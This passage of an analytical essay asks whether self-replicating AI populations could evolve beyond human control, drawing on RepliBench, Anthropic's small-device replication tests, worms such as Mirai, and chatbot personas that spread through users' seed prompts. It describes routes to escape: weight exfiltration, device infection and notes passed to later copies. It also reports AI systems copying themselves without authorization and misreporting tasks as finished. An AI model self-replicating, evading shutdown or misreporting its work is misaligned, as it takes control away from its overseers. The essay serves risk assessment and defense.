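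## Applying the checks to AI systems in use

Whether self-copying variants can take over a population depends on four things: whether copies inherit differences, whether some variants leave more copies than others, whether those copies can reproduce, and whether people can stop them. Most real populations of AI systems pass some of these checks and fail others.

### Commercial models

A company that sells access to a chatbot runs many copies of one weights file, starting more when demand rises and shutting some down when it falls. Because every new copy comes from that same file, it inherits nothing from an earlier copy that handled its conversations unusually well. These copies therefore fail the check for inherited differences, however many the company runs.

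Versions of a model do differ. A company might run 50,000 copies of its new model and 2,000 of its old one, then retire the old one. The instructions customers write also differ, and a firm could reuse those of its best sales agent for a thousand new agents. In both cases selection acts on inherited differences, but the domestication argument is strongest here because the company or the customer makes every copy and can stop.

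The size of these models also makes them hard to copy without permission. Some may have more than 5 trillion weights, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, and must run in data centers, where their developers can monitor them and shut them down. At one byte per weight, 5 trillion weights take up 5 terabytes, which is 1,250 times the memory of a cheap TV box with 4 gigabytes. Cybersecurity experts say in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that moving even hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. This protection weakens as smaller models become more capable.

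### Families of open-weight models

Fine-tuned versions of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, clearly pass the first two checks. The Hugging Face family trees show that fine-tuned models resemble their parents, and that a few models have thousands of descendants while most have none. But people make every descendant, and a model contributes to the next one only by being good enough that somebody wants to build on it.

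The original developer has little control over an open-weight model after releasing it. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the safeguards of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI found that the model may resist manipulative prompts better than other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated, but noted that people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards. A model's descendants therefore inherit its safety training only if users leave it in place.

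Suppose 1% of the models in a family no longer refuse harmful requests, and users build on these twice as often as on the others. After seven generations, models that don't refuse would make up 56% of the family. This would happen without anyone planning it or any model copying itself. Counting each model's descendants could show whether users have such a preference.

### Computer worms

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic, 2026) defines a worm as a program that spreads between computers by copying itself, without human help. Worms need no intelligence to spread. The Morris worm of 1988 reached roughly a tenth of the computers on the early internet. It often started new copies on machines it had already infected, which slowed them so badly that their owners noticed.

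Worms pass the two checks that commercial models fail, since their copies reproduce and nobody has to approve the copying. But most worms fail the check for inherited differences because their copies are all identical.

Some malicious programs change their appearance with each copy to avoid detection. This produces variation but not necessarily heredity. If each copy gets a new disguise at random, a copy with an unusually good disguise cannot pass it on, so the next generation is no better hidden than the last.

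The malicious program Mirai took over internet-connected cameras and routers. After its author published the code in 2016, other people wrote many variants, which competed for the same devices. This was selection without the device owners' consent. Programmers wrote the heritable changes, but Godfrey-Smith's conditions allow deliberate mutations. Mirai's descendants come closer to an ecosystem scenario than any AI system has, although they changed only as fast as people rewrote them.

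Many devices can be hijacked. Kimwolf, a more recent network of hijacked devices, included more than 2 million at its peak, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes and cheap routers, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

### What RepliBench measured

An AI agent could in principle combine a worm's reproduction with the variation found among open-weight models. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, which has 20 groups of tasks that test the separate abilities this would require. The tasks measure whether an agent can obtain a model's weights, install itself on new computers, acquire money or computing time, and keep its access while avoiding human control.

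AISI tested seven leading models. The best had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task groups, and on 9 of the 20 with the hardest versions. This standard is generous because, if attempts are independent, a success rate of only 6.7% per attempt gives a 50% chance of at least one success in ten. An escaped agent might not get ten attempts before somebody noticed a failed one.

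The models did well at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency. They failed completely at a simulated identity check like those banks use, and they struggled to set up copies that kept running. Some scores may have understated what the models could do, because models sometimes noticed they were in a simulation and refused to continue. Other models reported finishing tasks they had not attempted.

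AISI treats failure on the component tasks as more informative than success. A model that fails any of them probably cannot replicate by itself, but one that can do them all might still be unable to combine them. An agent with an even chance of completing each of four separate steps would complete all four about 6% of the time.

RepliBench's recursive replication task directly tests fitness, as distinct from the number of copies made. An agent has to install a copy of itself on another machine, and the copy then has to do the same.

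AISI's results are for models from early 2025, and agents have improved greatly since. Müller and colleagues report that by mid-2026, AI systems had replicated themselves without explicit prompting and had exploited security flaws to make unauthorized copies of themselves.

### Anthropic's warning about small models

On October 12, 2026, Zhou and Freeman warned that small AI models might be only months away from replicating themselves on cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes. A model with 9 billion weights could already get an AI model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the steps individually, but made mistakes when combining them.

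GLM-5.2, a larger model, completed the whole process in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that small replicators that carry their own weights may be possible soon afterward.

In the main test, the researchers planted a worm on one of eight cloud computers that behaved like Android devices. With GLM-5.2 in control, the worm set up a working AI model on all eight machines in four of five trials, and on seven in the other. But the model it installed was much smaller than GLM-5.2, with 8 billion weights, according to 华尔街见闻. Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) object that the controlling model ran elsewhere.

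This objection matters a great deal for the evolutionary argument. If the controlling model had been shut down, the installed models would have had to continue the copying themselves, which small models could not yet do reliably. They resemble Spiegelman's RNA, which multiplied only while researchers supplied the enzyme. The test counted installed models, but possibly none of them could reproduce without help.

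Nolan reports further objections from Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, who pointed out that Anthropic's own software launched the agents, the researchers told them to spread, and the target machines required no password. Anthropic's researchers accept much of this. Saxton (2026) notes in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that they call the results an upper bound and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

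The missing passwords are a serious limitation, because a real agent would often fail to get in. The instruction to spread is less important. If a criminal tells an agent to copy itself and each copy receives the same instruction, the instruction is an inherited trait that increases reproduction, and selection can act on it regardless of who wrote it.

Saxton also tried a much smaller model, with 1 billion weights, on a cheap home computer. It had permission to control three devices, but it tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist. This is weak evidence because he tested one model for one evening, but a replicator that invented devices would waste many of its attempts to copy itself.

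### Notes that later copies inherit

Zhou and Freeman also tested whether small models could pass on what they had learned. Each model left notes for later copies about its attempts to set up an AI model on a device. Nolan reports that the first generation succeeded 45% of the time and the best later generation 84%. The experiment ran for six generations, and according to 华尔街见闻, the model's weights never changed.

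This is Lamarckian inheritance, and improvements of this size could decide whether a lineage survives. Suppose each copy tries to install itself on two new devices before the owner removes it, and setup is the only step that can fail. If setup succeeds 45% of the time, each copy leaves 0.9 working copies on average and the lineage dies out, whereas at 84% it leaves 1.68 and the lineage grows. A lineage that started with useful notes could therefore spread where an otherwise identical one disappeared.

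The experiment did not show selection. Later copies improved because they had more notes to read, and no lineage with good notes displaced one with bad notes. Observing such displacement would have required several lineages competing for the same devices.

Any such population would grow slowly. Zhou and Freeman expect it to take days to double. If one copy doubled every three days without interruption, its descendants would need about two months to occupy 2 million devices. Running a more capable model on such hardware would also be slow. Saxton reports that when the researchers split a model with 26 billion weights across 15 TV boxes, it produced 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, writing a note of 1,000 tokens takes about 43 minutes.

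Slow growth gives defenders time, and they can look for the gigabytes of data each copy has to transfer. They would not need to find every copy, but they could not shut the population off from one central point. In a passage quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), Anthropic recommends making devices harder to infect and preparing for replicators that are "here to stay".

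### Agents that copy only text

An agent may not have to copy model weights to reproduce. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents such as OpenClaw, which consist of a few text files and an open-source program that sends requests to a language model. Such an agent could reproduce by copying the text files to another computer. Copying would take seconds, and the agent could edit the files as it copied them, so heredity and variation would be easy to achieve.

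However, each copy needs access to a language model, and if a company owns that model, it can refuse to serve the copy. Like the parasites in Tierra, these agents could reproduce only while they had access to another program. A provider that recognized them could end a whole lineage at once. Providers lose this control if the agents can use open-weight models on computers that no provider monitors.

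*Personality Self-Replicators* does not consider such agents a likely threat to human survival, and compares their potential harm to that of computer viruses. It also warns that the problem could escalate quickly once evolution began. Of the possible AI replicators discussed here, these seem the easiest to create and for variation to improve. However, the essay describes a risk rather than an observed population.

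### Chatbot personas that users repost

One observed case involves even less machinery. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, looked through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, whose owners believed they had "awakened" a chatbot. The chatbots had adopted personas with strikingly similar interests, especially in spirals, recursion and their own consciousness. Many users then began posting on behalf of their personas.

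Some of these posts could produce more personas. Users and their chatbots wrote "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", longer files that preserve a particular persona so it can continue elsewhere. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half worked. Users also moved personas from one company's model to another's, often at the chatbot's suggestion.

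This looks like a complete life cycle. A seed produces a persona, the persona encourages its user to post, and another reader copies the seed. The seeds also vary, and a user who edits one passes on the edited version. If some wordings lead to more reposting, selection should favor them.

But the personas' resemblance may not come from inheritance. Lopez reports almost no sign of them before January 2025 and a sharp rise in their numbers at the start of April, soon after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind most cases. Lopez thinks GPT-4o was almost the only model that produced such personas without prompting. If thousands of users received similar personas directly from the same model, the personas would look alike even if nobody had copied a seed, and it would be wrong to count them as one another's descendants.

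Seeds might even be unable to sustain themselves. Suppose ten readers try each seed, half of them get a persona, and one in ten of those users posts a new seed. Each seed then leads to only 0.5 new ones on average, and the chain soon ends. This would be hard to notice if the model kept producing personas on its own, just as a steady leak of escaped agents would make it hard to notice that their lineages were dying out. Investigators could check by looking for peculiar wording that passes from one seed into later ones, and by counting new seeds after a company withdraws or changes the model.

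In a comment on *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a reader suggested that users may repost these texts because they believe they are helping fellow sentient beings. The reader called this misguided altruism rather than parasitism. It could be both, since a text might spread because it appeals to people's kindness. But the users' motive matters for control because, unlike an infected router, they decide whether to post and would stop if they changed their minds.

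*Persona Parasitology* argues that the comparison with parasites should also yield predictions. One would be that personas that spread through their users' posts do better if they leave those users able to keep posting, since a persona that led its user into a breakdown might lose its only means of reproduction. Lopez found that psychosis was the exception, which fits this prediction, but it would also be the exception if severe reactions were rare for some other reason.

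### Several generations outside a laboratory

Open-weight models are the best-documented case of several generations of varying descendants outside a laboratory. Some of their recorded lineages are dozens of generations long, and people made every model in them. Malicious programs such as Mirai also have long lines of varying descendants. These programs spread without their victims' permission, but programmers wrote their new traits. Personas may also have passed through several generations, but nobody has traced seeds from one user to the next and counted the branches.

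There is no public record of an AI agent outside a laboratory whose descendants kept reproducing without permission while passing on differences that affected how well they spread. Such a population could exist unnoticed, though a large one would be hard to hide. Agents have made copies in tests, and small models have inherited notes for six generations, but researchers started and ended these lineages.

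### A proposed evolvability assessment

In July 2026, Rana and Singh proposed adding an *evolvability risk assessment* to existing checks on AI systems, so that regulators could identify the risk of such populations before they form. They argue that current rules concentrate on matters such as a model's abilities, its intended use and human oversight. Checking these would not show that a product its developer updates occasionally had become a population of agents that persist, change and compete.

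The assessment would measure the five properties that Rana and Singh think could let a deployed system become a lineage, from starting its own copies to reaching outside resources. One of the five is selection pressures, which include rewards, market success, survival and the evasion of controls, so an assessor would have to examine the system's surroundings as well as its code.

Developers would then have to meet fixed conditions before release. An agent could not acquire cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision. Each variant would carry a digital signature that the developer could revoke, and independent records would cover risky actions. The agent would also have to pass shutdown tests in conditions unlike its training.

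These conditions would be most effective for commercial agents, because a regulator can identify their developers. They would do little about a stolen model or a modified open-weight one, because revoking a signature stops a model only on computers that check the signature. They also would not cover the personas, which reproduced through users' posts without deploying anything.

The proposal also sets no thresholds for the five properties. A coding agent that keeps notes, starts helpers and competes for customers has all five to some degree, as many ordinary products soon will. To distinguish these from dangerous systems, a regulator would need to know how many working successors each copy produces once people stop making copies, and how many of its changes persist in those successors' own successors. AISI's recursive replication task shows that part of this can be tested.

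| Case | Do copies inherit differences? | Do some variants leave more copies? | Can the copies reproduce? | Can people stop reproduction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one commercial model | No, apart from instructions and notes that people reuse | Only between versions or sets of instructions | No, the company starts each one | Yes |
| Families of open-weight models | Yes | Yes, very unequally | Only when people build on them | Each user can, but nobody can recall every copy |
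| Computer worms | Usually not, unless programmers write new variants | Yes, between variants | Yes | Only by removing them or securing the devices |
| Agents in replication tests | Yes, when they pass on notes | Not shown for competing lineages | In part, often with outside help | Yes, in the tests |
| Personas that users repost | Probably, through seeds and spores | Plausible, but nobody has counted | Yes, if users keep posting | Partly, through users, websites and model developers |
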